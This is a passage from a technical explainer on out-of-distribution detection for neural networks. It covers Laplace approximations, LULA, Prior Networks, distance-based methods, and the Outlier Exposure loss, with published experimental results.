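| Test outliers | Mean confidence, ordinary network | Mean confidence, Laplace | AUROC, ordinary network | AUROC, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 62.5% | 45.9% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
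| LSUN scenes | 74.5% | 57.4% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| Noise multiplied by 2,000 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 10.9% | 100.0% |

The ordinary network was nearly always more confident about the magnified noise than about real CIFAR-10 images, and temperature scaling did not help (10.0% AUROC). The Laplace approximation solved this completely, but that test used a magnified version of the noise in the tuning set. The photographs are a better test of whether the tuning carries over to other outliers. Tuning on noise substantially lowered the network's confidence about them but raised AUROC by less than one point, so they were hardly easier to separate from ID images. Mean confidence on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.1% to 92.8%.

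On handwritten digits (MNIST), the last-layer version failed the noise test, with a mean confidence of 99.9% and an AUROC of 9.6%, which shows that a confidence limit below 100% can still be much too high to be useful. A Laplace approximation over all layers, which takes more computation, reached an AUROC of 97.3%.

### Adding units that affect only the uncertainty

The prior precision is a single number, so it offers little control over which inputs become uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations*, proposed a more flexible method called LULA. It adds hidden units to a trained network and sets their connections to the original units and to the output to zero, so the predictions stay the same. Under the Laplace approximation, however, the zero weights in the last layer are also uncertain. Because a nonzero weight would let the hidden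 unit's activation change the logit, this uncertainty adds to $v$. A unit that responds strongly to outliers and weakly to ID images would raise the uncertainty mainly where it is needed.

LULA trains the incoming weights of these units to minimize the average entropy on ID images minus the average entropy on outliers. The auxiliary outliers were downscaled ImageNet pictures for image classification and uniform noise for small demonstration problems. The original network remains intact. Training the units took about 20 seconds on one graphics processor.

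The experiments also included a Laplace approximation whose prior was tuned on the same ImageNet pictures, and a network trained on those pictures with Outlier Exposure. The table gives FPR95 averaged over six outlier datasets. The paper's definition of FPR95 does not specify the positive class, so the figures should be compared only with one another.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
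| Ordinary network | 53.1% | 80.1% |
| Laplace, prior taken from training | 48.5% | 78.3% |
| The same with LULA units | 39.5% | 71.9% |
| Laplace, prior tuned on outliers | 23.7% | 75.4% |
| The same with LULA units | 22.9% | 68.4% |
| Outlier Exposure plus Laplace | 27.4% | 59.6% |

On CIFAR-10, tuning a single number on outliers halved the error and beat Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100 it helped much less, and on MNIST the error rose slightly, from 4.9% to 5.8%. The comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from the outliers, because the prior in the second row was the one implied by the training procedure and had not been tuned on ID data either. A fairer control would have tuned it on ID validation images.

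### Tuning by marginal likelihood

Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, recommend a method that needs neither outliers nor validation data. It chooses the prior with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over all weights that the prior allows:

$$p(D \mid \tau) = \int p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \tau)\, d\theta$$

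If the precision is very high, the prior gives little probability to the weights that fit the data. If it is very low, the prior spreads its probability over many weights that fit badly. The best value lies in between. The integral is intractable, but the Laplace approximation provides an estimate:

$$\log p(D \mid \tau) \approx \log p(D \mid \theta^*) + \log p(\theta^* \mid \tau) + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma$$

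where $d$ is the number of weights. A developer can maximize this estimate after training, or repeatedly during training to adjust the prior along the way.

Daxberger and colleagues call this more principled than tuning on validation data or outliers. But every term in the formula depends on the training data and the model, so it can't distinguish the medical measurement from the planet's temperature. It yields a prior that explains the labels well, which may or may not produce suitable uncertainty away from the training data.

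In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the default Laplace approximation, which uses marginal likelihood, reduced the average confidence on outliers from 76.1% to 69.0%. AUROC barely changed (92.1% to 92.2%). An ensemble of five separately trained networks did better on both measures (65.4% confidence and 94.0% AUROC) but required about five times as much training. These results do not show whether marginal likelihood beats tuning on outliers, since the experiments on tuned priors used different test sets or metrics.

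Marginal likelihood has uses beyond calibration. *laplax* (2025), which presents a software library for Laplace approximations, describes it as a scalable form of Occam's razor and cites its successful use in removing unneeded weights and selecting models.

### Is a prior tuned on outliers still a prior?

A prior is supposed to express beliefs held before seeing the data. If a developer chooses a prior because it makes the network unsure about a set of ImageNet pictures, one can object that the prior no longer expresses such beliefs, and that the resulting distribution is not a true posterior. In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021) considered treating the loss on outliers as part of the prior, but noted that a data-dependent prior is controversial.

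The objection is right about how to interpret the prior, but it applies to more than tuning with outliers. Maximizing the marginal likelihood also chooses the prior from data, and then uses the same data again in the likelihood. Any tuning after training has a similar problem, because the trained weights $\theta^*$ came from one prior and the covariance comes from another. *Being Bayesian* avoids the issue because its main theorems hold for any Gaussian distribution over the weights, whether or not it is a posterior. On that view, $\tau$ is a hyperparameter like the perturbation size in ODIN, and the developer should judge it by test results. However, the developer can then no longer justify the network's probabilities as the consequences of a prior belief.

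A second reply is to leave the prior alone and put the outliers into the likelihood, as ordinary training data. Kristiadi and colleagues tried four ways of doing this:

- **None class:** The network gets one extra class, and every outlier has that class as its label.
- **Soft labels:** Labels are probability vectors, and an outlier's label gives every class the same probability.
- **Mixed labels:** ID images keep ordinary labels, and only outliers get soft ones.
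- **Outlier Exposure likelihood:** Each outlier appears once with every possible label, which reproduces the Outlier Exposure loss up to a constant factor.

They consider the none class the cleanest option in Bayesian terms because it needs only an ordinary dataset with one more label. Soft labels worked well on MNIST but poorly on CIFAR-10, apparently because the likelihood they require is numerically unstable for ordinary labels.

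The auxiliary outliers were again ImageNet images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and the test outliers came from six datasets not used in training or tuning. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on ID data.

| Method | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 52.4% | 81.0% | 10.0% | 14.3% |
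| Outlier Exposure | 22.8% | 54.0% | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| Laplace | 53.6% | 81.3% | 7.5% | 8.3% |
| Laplace, Outlier Exposure likelihood | 23.3% | 53.9% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Laplace, none class | 20.1% | 47.4% | 6.6% | 6.1% |

The second and fourth rows use essentially the same outlier loss, with and without the Laplace approximation. Their detection errors are almost identical, so the outliers account for nearly all of the improvement in detection. The Laplace approximation improves calibration on ID data. The none class detected outliers best among these methods, but an ensemble of non-Bayesian networks with a none class did better, with errors of 17.0% and 44.4%.

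Kristiadi and colleagues also replaced the ImageNet pictures with "smooth noise", made by scrambling and blurring the training images and rescaling their contrast. The error of the none-class method rose to 26.4% on CIFAR-10 and 64.5% on CIFAR-100. Both errors are still well below those of the Laplace approximation without outliers, but the increase on CIFAR-100 shows how much the choice of outliers matters. Kristiadi and colleagues say it is unclear where developers could find suitable outliers for specialized problems such as medical analysis. On corrupted ID images, the network also tends to move probability to the none class, which makes its confidence in the correct class too low.

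### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, use "prior" in a different sense. Their networks have fixed weights but output a distribution over class probabilities for each input. The aim is to distinguish familiar but ambiguous images, such as a badly written digit that could be a 3 or an 8, from images unlike anything in the training data. The two look the same in a softmax output.

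The output is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number $\alpha_c$ per class. The predicted probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the $\alpha_c$. With three classes, the values (100, 100, 100) and (1, 1, 1) both give each class a probability of one third. With (100, 100, 100), the distribution is concentrated tightly around equal probabilities, which is the desired output for an ambiguous image. With (1, 1, 1), it is flat, so every combination of class probabilities is equally likely, which is the desired output for an outlier.

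Setting $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$ turns the predicted probabilities into an ordinary softmax. Ordinary training therefore leaves $\alpha_0$ undetermined, because multiplying all the $\alpha_c$ by the same number does not change the probabilities. To fix it, Malinin and Gales train on both kinds of data:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{sharp target} \,\|\, \text{output})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{flat target} \,\|\, \text{output})\big]$$

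KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the output distribution is from the target. The sharp target concentrates on the correct class, with $\alpha_0$ set to 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for the digit datasets. The flat target has every $\alpha_c$ equal to 1.

Malinin and Gales used different auxiliary outliers for each ID dataset. For MNIST, they generated artificial images with a simple statistical model and increased its variance to push the images toward the edge of the digit data. For house numbers they used CIFAR-10, and for CIFAR-10 they used CIFAR-100.

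With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the network's maximum class probability detected house numbers with an AUROC of 98.1%, compared with 90.1% for an ordinary network. AUROC rose from 87.5% to 94.3% on TinyImageNet and from 86.4% to 95.6% on CIFAR-100, but the network had trained on outliers from CIFAR-100. Classification error increased from 8.0% to 8.5%.

Measuring the flatness of the whole Dirichlet distribution instead of using the maximum probability added little on these datasets (98.5% on house numbers), so most of the benefit may come from training on outliers, which the ordinary network did not do. The Dirichlet output helped much more when Malinin and Gales added strong noise to MNIST digits during both training and testing, which made the classes hard to tell apart. Using an ordinary network's entropy to detect images of unfamiliar handwritten characters then gave an AUROC of only 58.4%,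 compared with 99.8% for the flatness measure.

Later work changed the loss and extended the method to predicting continuous quantities. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) notes that the classification version is about as accurate as a single ordinary network, and so typically less accurate than an ensemble.

### Distance-based networks

Another way to represent unfamiliarity is to let the network assign low scores to all classes. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor detectors, both tuned on outliers, measure distances only after training. DUQ, the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, builds distance into the classifier. It stores a center $e_c$ for each class and computes

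$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $f(x)$ is the feature vector, $W_c$ is a learned matrix for the class and $n$ is the length of the center vector. The network predicts the class with the highest $K_c$. If all the values are low, the input is far from every class and may be an outlier.

One setting is the length scale $\sigma$, which determines how quickly the score falls with distance. The other is the weight of a penalty that keeps the scores sensitive to changes in the input. Without this penalty, the network can map outliers to the same features as ID images, which is called feature collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues propose a way to tune both settings without examples of outliers. They admit that their argument for why the penalty prevents collapse is speculative, though the penalty mattered in their experiments.

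DUQ has been hard to scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not reach reasonable quality with a larger network on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until the experimenters replaced the penalty with another form of regularization. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues outperformed DUQ with DDU, a simpler method that trains a softmax network with regularized features and then fits Gaussians to them. DDU needs no tuning on outliers and matched ensembles on several benchmarks.

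A recent survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), describes such methods as attractive when a system must respond quickly, because they need only one pass through the network. But it warns that their reliability is sensitive to the architecture and training choices, which a developer without outliers must make using only ID data.

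## How Outlier Exposure trains a network

Outlier Exposure (OE) trains the classifier on outliers, unlike DUQ and DDU, which are designed to recognize unfamiliar inputs without training on any. Other groups had already used nearly the same loss, but with small or artificial sets of outliers.

### Earlier networks trained to be unsure

No threshold can separate outliers from ID images if the classifier gives both the same confidence. For this reason Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, changed the training instead of the detector. (The same group later built the Mahalanobis detector.) They added a term for outliers to the ordinary classification loss:

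$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\|\, p(x))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability, and $\beta$ is the weight of the term. The divergence is zero when the network's output $p(x)$ is uniform.

The first experiments used real images as outliers, with mixed results. A house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 images as outliers caught practically all TinyImageNet images while accepting 95% of in-distribution images, compared with 49.0% caught without the extra term. With the two datasets swapped, the method failed on TinyImageNet. The CIFAR-10 classifier caught 99.8% of house numbers, the outliers it had trained on, but the extra term reduced the share of TinyImageNet images it caught from 13.6% to 9.9%.

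Lee and colleagues thought the house numbers did not cover the other outliers well enough, and outliers close to the ID data would work better. They illustrated this with two classes of points in a plane. When they scattered 100 outliers over the whole plane, the network remained overconfident around the classes. When they placed 100 outliers in a smaller square around the classes, it was confident only at the classes themselves. Scattering more outliers over the whole plane would also have solved the problem, but the space of possible images is far too large to fill this way.

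Lee and colleagues therefore generated their outliers with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. Normally the generator learns to imitate the training images. They also penalized it for images that the classifier was confident about, which pushed its images toward the edge of the ID data. They alternated between training the classifier and training the GAN. This method raised the share of LSUN scenes that the CIFAR-10 classifier detected from 14.0% to 39.1%. However, they used 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate, so this version also needed known outliers.

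Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, compared two ways of training on real outliers. The older one uses a background class, also called a none class. They objected that this forces the features of all outliers into one region, even when the outliers are very different from each other or some resemble a known class. Their alternative, the Entropic Open-Set loss, keeps the original classes and rewards the network for giving them equal probabilities on outliers. Its outlier term is the same as Lee and colleagues', apart from a constant.

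They also proposed the Objectosphere loss, which acts on the length of the feature vector. It penalizes ID images whose vectors are shorter than a chosen minimum and outliers whose vectors have any length at all. If the final layer has no constant terms, a zero feature vector makes all logits zero and therefore all class probabilities equal.

The table shows the share of ID images that each network classified correctly and accepted, at the threshold that lets through one outlier in 1,000. The training outliers were handwritten letters for the digit classifier and half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 classifier.

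| Training | Digits, tested on Devanagari characters | CIFAR-10, tested on house numbers | CIFAR-10, tested on the other half of CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 29.5% | 7.1% |
| Background class | 44.0% | 30.2% | 16.0% |
| Entropic Open-Set | 87.5% | 23.4% | 17.8% |
| Objectosphere | 91.1% | 33.9% | 18.7% |

The entropic loss worked very well for digits but made the CIFAR-10 classifier worse at rejecting house numbers. Dhamija and colleagues also found that a digit classifier trained with letters as outliers could reject CIFAR images, but one trained with CIFAR images as outliers could not reject letters. They attributed this to the letters' close resemblance to digits.

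### What Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich changed

Hendrycks and colleagues kept the loss but used large, varied collections of real examples instead of a GAN or one small dataset. For the CIFAR and house-number classifiers, the auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. For classifiers of larger images, they came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and for text classifiers, they were sentences from Wikipedia.

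Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich also did not tune the method to each test set. Lee and colleagues had chosen new settings for every kind of outlier, as had Liang and colleagues for ODIN. Hendrycks and colleagues stress in their code repository that OE needs neither a separate model for each outlier dataset nor validation examples from it. They use one network for each ID dataset and test it on all the outliers.

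Hendrycks and colleagues drew the auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the source of the CIFAR images, so they removed every CIFAR picture from the outliers. But the remaining images included other pictures of CIFAR classes, such as cats and ships, so some of the outliers were in-distribution. The collection's creators later withdrew it because it contained offensive images. Hendrycks and colleagues now also offer a set of 300,000 images, from which they removed the CIFAR classes and the classes of two scene datasets.

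### The objective and its gradient

In general form, OE minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{in}}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{out}}\big[L_{\text{OE}}\big(f(x'),f(x),y\big)\big]\Big]$$

where $f$ is the network, $L$ is the loss of its normal task, $x$ is an ID example with label $y$, and $x'$ is an auxiliary outlier. The hyperparameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outlier loss $L_{\text{OE}}$, whose form depends on the model and the detector. It can take the ID example as an argument because some models need to compare the two inputs.

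For a classifier with $k$ classes and an MSP detector, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log p_c(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The second is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the network's output. This equals the divergence used by Lee and colleagues plus the constant $\ln k$, so using either the cross-entropy or the divergence trains the network in the same way.

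Suppose a network with three classes gives an outlier the probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). The outlier loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}(\ln 0.90 + \ln 0.08 + \ln 0.02) = 2.18$$

The loss reaches its minimum of $\ln 3 = 1.10$ when the probabilities are equal. Almost all of the loss comes from the two unlikely classes. The class at 0.90 contributes 0.04, while the one at 0.02 contributes 1.30.

To see how training changes the logits, substitute the softmax formula, in which $\log p_c = z_c - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The outlier loss becomes

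$$\log\sum_j e^{z_j} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_c z_c$$

pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.oe*, part of a software library for OOD detection, computes the loss in this form with a default weight of 0.5. The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$, and that of the second is $1/k$. Multiplying by the weight gives the gradient

$$\lambda\Big(p_i - \frac{1}{k}\Big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the gradient in the example is (0.28, −0.13, −0.16). Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the first logit and raises the other two. A step of size 1 applied directly to the logits would reduce the top probability from 0.90 to 0.86. In practice, training changes the weights, so the step also affects the logits of other images.

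For an ID image the gradient has the same form, but the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, instead of $1/k$ for every class. An outlier therefore acts as a training example that belongs equally to every class. The entries of its gradient sum to zero, so the loss evens out the logits but, unlike the Objectosphere loss, does not directly make them small.

Maximizing the entropy of the output would have the same optimum as the OE loss but a different gradient. If the network gives an outlier probabilities of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, the gradient of the OE loss with respect to the top logit is 0.665 before weighting. The gradient for entropy is only 0.014, because entropy barely changes when the output is almost certain. The OE loss therefore corrects the most overconfident predictions on outliers much faster.

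### The ideal prediction

A network that could output any probabilities for any input, with unlimited data, would balance the two losses separately at each point. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of ID data and auxiliary outliers at $x$, that is, how common inputs like $x$ are in each. Let $q_c(x)$ be the true probability of class $c$ for an ID example at $x$. At the optimum, the two gradients on every logit cancel:

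$$p_{\text{in}}(x)\big(p_c - q_c(x)\big) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\Big(p_c - \frac{1}{k}\Big) = 0$$

Solving for $p_c$ gives

$$p_c^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,q_c(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\,\frac{1}{k}}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

The ideal output is a weighted average of the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution, with weights $p_{\text{in}}$ and $\lambda p_{\text{out}}$. The table shows this output for an image whose class is certain, with ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$.

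| $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ | Top probability |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.996 |
| 1 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.25 |

The first row suggests why stray pictures of cats among the auxiliary outliers should do little harm. If cat pictures are 100 times as common in the ID data as among the outliers, the stray ones lower the ideal confidence by less than half a percentage point.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved this result and used it to work out what an OE network's confidence measures. The MSP of the ideal network is

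$$\frac{1}{k} + P(\text{in}\mid x)\Big(\max_c q_c(x) - \frac{1}{k}\Big), \qquad P(\text{in}\mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

$P(\text{in}\mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ is an ID example if outliers occur $\lambda$ times as often as ID examples. It depends on $x$ only through the ratio $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$. For images whose class is certain, an ideal OE network therefore ranks inputs by the density ratio between the ID data and the auxiliary outliers. An input that is rare in the ID data can still get high confidence if it is even rarer among the auxiliary outliers.

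Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a rescaling that recovers this probability, although they introduced it to improve calibration. The MSP is always at least $1/k$, so they subtracted $1/k$ from it and divided by $1 - 1/k$, which allows a confidence of zero. For the last row of the table, this gives $(0.25 - 0.1)/0.9 = 1/6$, which equals $P(\text{in}\mid x)$ when the outlier density is ten times the ID density and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

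For ambiguous images, the MSP also depends on the classifier's uncertainty about the class. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with a network that identifies the country of a one-euro coin from a photograph. One side of the coin has a national design, and the other is the same in every country. Given the common side, even a perfect classifier must assign all countries equal probability. If the auxiliary outliers are pictures of poker chips, OE trains the network to give them equal probabilities as well, so the MSP cannot separate a poker chip from the common side of a coin, although a background class could do so easily.

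### Does the density-ratio reading hold in practice?

Real networks are trained on limited data and may be far from the optimum, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested the theory experimentally. If OE estimates a density ratio, a network that estimates it directly should detect outliers about as well. They built a classifier with an extra output that learns to distinguish ID images from auxiliary outliers, then multiplied its $P(\text{in}\mid x)$ by the top class probability. They compared the methods in five experiments on three ID datasets. The table gives the average FPR95, with ID data as the positive class.

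| Method | Outliers missed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 60.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | 19.5% |
| Background class, top probability of a real class | 19.6% |
| Additional output alone | 18.9% |
| Additional output times top class probability | 18.4% |

All four methods that trained on outliers performed about equally well. This supports the theory, although similar averages do not prove that the networks compute the same thing.

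The classifier's uncertainty can matter a great deal for detecting near outliers. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as auxiliary outliers, the additional output alone missed 77.5% of CIFAR-100 images, the product of the two probabilities missed 58.8%, and OE missed 54.1%. Learning to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages helps little with CIFAR-100, but the classifier can still be uncertain about many CIFAR-100 images because they do not clearly belong to any CIFAR-10 class.

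A density ratio also depends on any difference between the two datasets, even an irrelevant one. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that resizing the outliers with a different method from the ID images was enough to make training fail. The network learned to recognize traces of the resizing, which reduced its outlier loss almost to zero, but it did not generalize to the test outliers. A very low outlier loss may therefore be a sign that the network has learned an irrelevant difference.

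House numbers were also too easy to distinguish from CIFAR-10. A network trained on them as auxiliary outliers missed almost none of them in the test, but it missed 54.3% of LSUN classroom scenes and 76.5% of photographs of faces. Lee and colleagues had seen the same failure with house numbers five years earlier.

### Inputs unlike both kinds of training data

The formula for $P(\text{in}\mid x)$ becomes zero divided by zero where both densities are zero. The loss does not constrain the network's output on such inputs, so the output depends on how the network extrapolates from its training data. This is a practical problem because even millions of images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images.

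OE also leaves the architecture unchanged. If the network uses ReLU units, the theorem of Hein and colleagues still applies, and confidence can approach 100% far from both kinds of training data.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend auxiliary outliers whose distribution covers the whole input space. Uniform noise formally meets this condition, since every possible image is equally likely. But the chance of drawing anything like a photograph is so small that training on noise provides almost no information about photographs. A network they trained to distinguish CIFAR-10 from uniform noise did so perfectly, yet its AUROC ranged from 35% to about 45% on five of six sets of real images and was 71% on the sixth.

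Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, solved the problem far from the data by building the ideal prediction into the model. They modeled both densities as mixtures of Gaussians and used the formula for $p_c^*(x)$ to combine them with an ordinary classifier. If the outlier Gaussians are all wider than the ID ones, the outlier density falls more slowly with distance. Far from the training data, $p_{\text{out}}$ is then much larger than $p_{\text{in}}$, and the formula gives every class a probability close to $1/k$. This holds even if the classifier is a ReLU network that gives one class a probability near 1.

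Meinke and Hein's model also provides an upper limit on its confidence throughout a neighborhood of an image. To test other detectors, they started from noise images and searched for small changes that raised the confidence as much as possible. They searched only where their own model's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times $1/k$. Each of the other detectors failed on at least one dataset, giving altered noise images confidence as high as that of typical ID images. Low confidence on a sample of noise images therefore does not guarantee low confidence on the noise images around them.

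The guarantee depends on the Gaussian mixtures, which describe images poorly. It ensures low confidence on inputs far from the training data, but not on near outliers.

### The training recipe

Hendrycks and colleagues usually applied OE to a network that had already learned its normal task. For CIFAR-10, they first trained a Wide ResNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the ID training data. They then fine-tuned a copy for 10 more epochs with the OE objective, updating all the weights. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, started at 0.001 instead of the original 0.1, so fine-tuning changed the network only gradually.

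Each step uses a batch of labeled ID images and a separate batch of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who followed the same training schedule, used 128 ID images and 256 outliers per step. The training code averages each loss over its own batch before applying the weight $\lambda$. Doubling the number of outliers in a batch therefore makes the estimate of their loss less noisy without giving that loss more weight.

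With these batch sizes, one epoch of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images uses about 100,000 outliers, and ten epochs use about a million. This agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues, who write that they often used only around 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images.

The recipe differed somewhat between tasks:

| Task | Network | Auxiliary outliers | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers | Wide ResNet | 80 Million Tiny Images | 10 epochs |
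| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | Wide ResNet | ImageNet-22K | 10 epochs |
| Places365 (scenes) | ResNet-18 | ImageNet-22K | 5 epochs |
| Text classification | Two-layer recurrent network | Wikipedia sentences | 2 epochs |

Training with OE from the start usually gave better results but took more time and sometimes more memory. If some classes are much more common than others, a developer could use the class frequencies as the target for outliers instead of equal probabilities. Hendrycks and colleagues found equal probabilities good enough for their datasets.

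The finished classifier works like any other, and the detector can still use the MSP as its score. It can also use the outlier loss, which takes all the class probabilities into account. In the Outlier Exposure experiments, the outlier loss worked somewhat better than the MSP, especially with many classes.

### Choosing the weight of the outlier loss

Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, early in their experiments. They chose values that barely affected classification accuracy. For images, the OOD tuning set consisted of uniform noise and altered ID images:

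- **Averages:** the arithmetic or geometric mean of two images, pixel by pixel
- **Jigsaws:** an image cut into 16 square patches and put back together in a different order
- **Speckle noise:** random grain added to an image
- **Color changes:** shifted and reordered color channels, or inverted colors

A developer can make all of these without collecting any outliers, and none comes from a test dataset. However, some are not clearly out-of-distribution. Under the class-based definition of Zhang and colleagues, a grainy photograph of a dog is still in-distribution. Tuning on such images favors a network that becomes unsure when picture quality drops, even if its answer is right. The list contains only images, so it does not explain the choice of 1.0 for text.

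For an ideal network, $\lambda$ would not change the ranking of images whose class is certain, since it multiplies every density ratio by the same number. It would change how unfamiliar images rank against ambiguous ones. Suppose image A's class is certain but the image is equally common in both datasets, while image B is 100 times as common in the ID data but its most likely class has a true probability of 60%. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, the ideal confidence is 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B, so A ranks higher. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 lowers A's confidence to 0.55, while B's stays at about 0.60, so B ranks higher.

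In practice $\lambda$ can matter much more than this. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained OE networks from scratch with five values of $\lambda$, using OpenImages as auxiliary outliers. The table again gives FPR95 with ID data as the positive class. Smooth noise is blurred random noise with its contrast stretched.

| $\lambda$ | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, smooth noise | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images |
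|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.3% | 52.4% | 56.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.25 | 16.2% | 46.4% | 48.9% | 83.0% |
| 0.5 | 16.0% | 36.4% | 4.6% | 82.9% |
| 1.0 | 15.2% | 35.0% | 0.1% | 84.6% |
| 2.0 | 16.0% | 33.3% | 1.7% | 83.3% |

The choice of $\lambda$ hardly mattered for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, a low weight left the network confident about many far outliers, while none of the weights helped much with near ones. Accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point on both datasets. The smaller differences may be chance, since the error on smooth noise had a standard deviation of about five percentage points over five runs at $\lambda = 1$. Values of 0.5 or more seem reasonable here, which makes it less worrying that Hendrycks and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ on such artificial outliers.

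### Outlier losses for other models

A density model estimates how probable an input is and has no classes to spread probability over. Hendrycks and colleagues used PixelCNN++, which predicts an image one pixel at a time. The detection score is the number of bits per pixel, which is high for improbable images. Before OE, the model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

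Their outlier loss compares an ID image with an outlier:

$$\max\big\{0,\; n + \mathrm{nll}(x_{\text{in}}) - \mathrm{nll}(x_{\text{out}})\big\}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels and nll, the negative log-likelihood, is the total number of bits for the image. The loss is zero once the outlier needs at least one more bit per pixel than the ID image. If the ID image needs 3.0 bits per pixel and the outlier 2.5, the loss is 1.5 per pixel, and training makes the ID image more probable and the outlier less probable. Without the margin, the model could keep reducing the loss indefinitely by making outliers less probable. PixelCNN++ was fine-tuned with this loss for two epochs.

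A language model predicts the next word or character, so it acts as a classifier with one class per vocabulary item. Outlier Exposure uses the same loss as for other classifiers, rewarding equal probabilities for all items at each position in an outlier text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a uniform prediction gives a loss of 13.3 bits per word, far higher than a good model's loss on familiar text. The detector flags texts with a high loss per word or character.

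In these experiments, the ID data was the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and the auxiliary outliers came from Wikipedia. For the character model, Hendrycks and colleagues converted the Wikipedia text to lowercase and removed characters that never occur in the Penn Treebank. Otherwise, a single capital letter could have revealed an outlier, as traces of resizing can in images.

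Some classifiers have a confidence branch, an additional output $b(x)$ between 0 and 1 that estimates how much to trust the prediction. For these classifiers, OE adds $0.5\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\log b(x)]$ to the original loss, which pushes $b(x)$ toward zero on outliers. Unlike the classifier loss, this term has no minimum, because $\log b(x)$ decreases without limit as $b(x)$ approaches zero.

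When a classifier can assign several labels to one image, OE trains it to give every label a low probability on outliers. A uniform target is unnecessary because the probabilities do not have to add up to 100%.

The last variant is a reject class, which works like the background class of Dhamija and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues found it less competitive than equal probabilities. But Kristiadi and colleagues later got lower detection errors with a reject class than with OE, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found little difference when they trained both in the same way. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of score. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with OpenImages, the same background-class network missed 18.8% of outliers on average when the score was the probability of the background class and 16.5% when it was the top probability among the real classes, compared with 15.2% for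 OE.

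## What the Outlier Exposure experiments found

Hendrycks and colleagues tested Outlier Exposure on five image classifiers, three text classifiers, density models, and language models. For each ID dataset, they tested one network on a range of outliers that they had not used for training or for choosing settings. The tests used one outlier for every five ID examples, and the classifier results are averages over ten runs.

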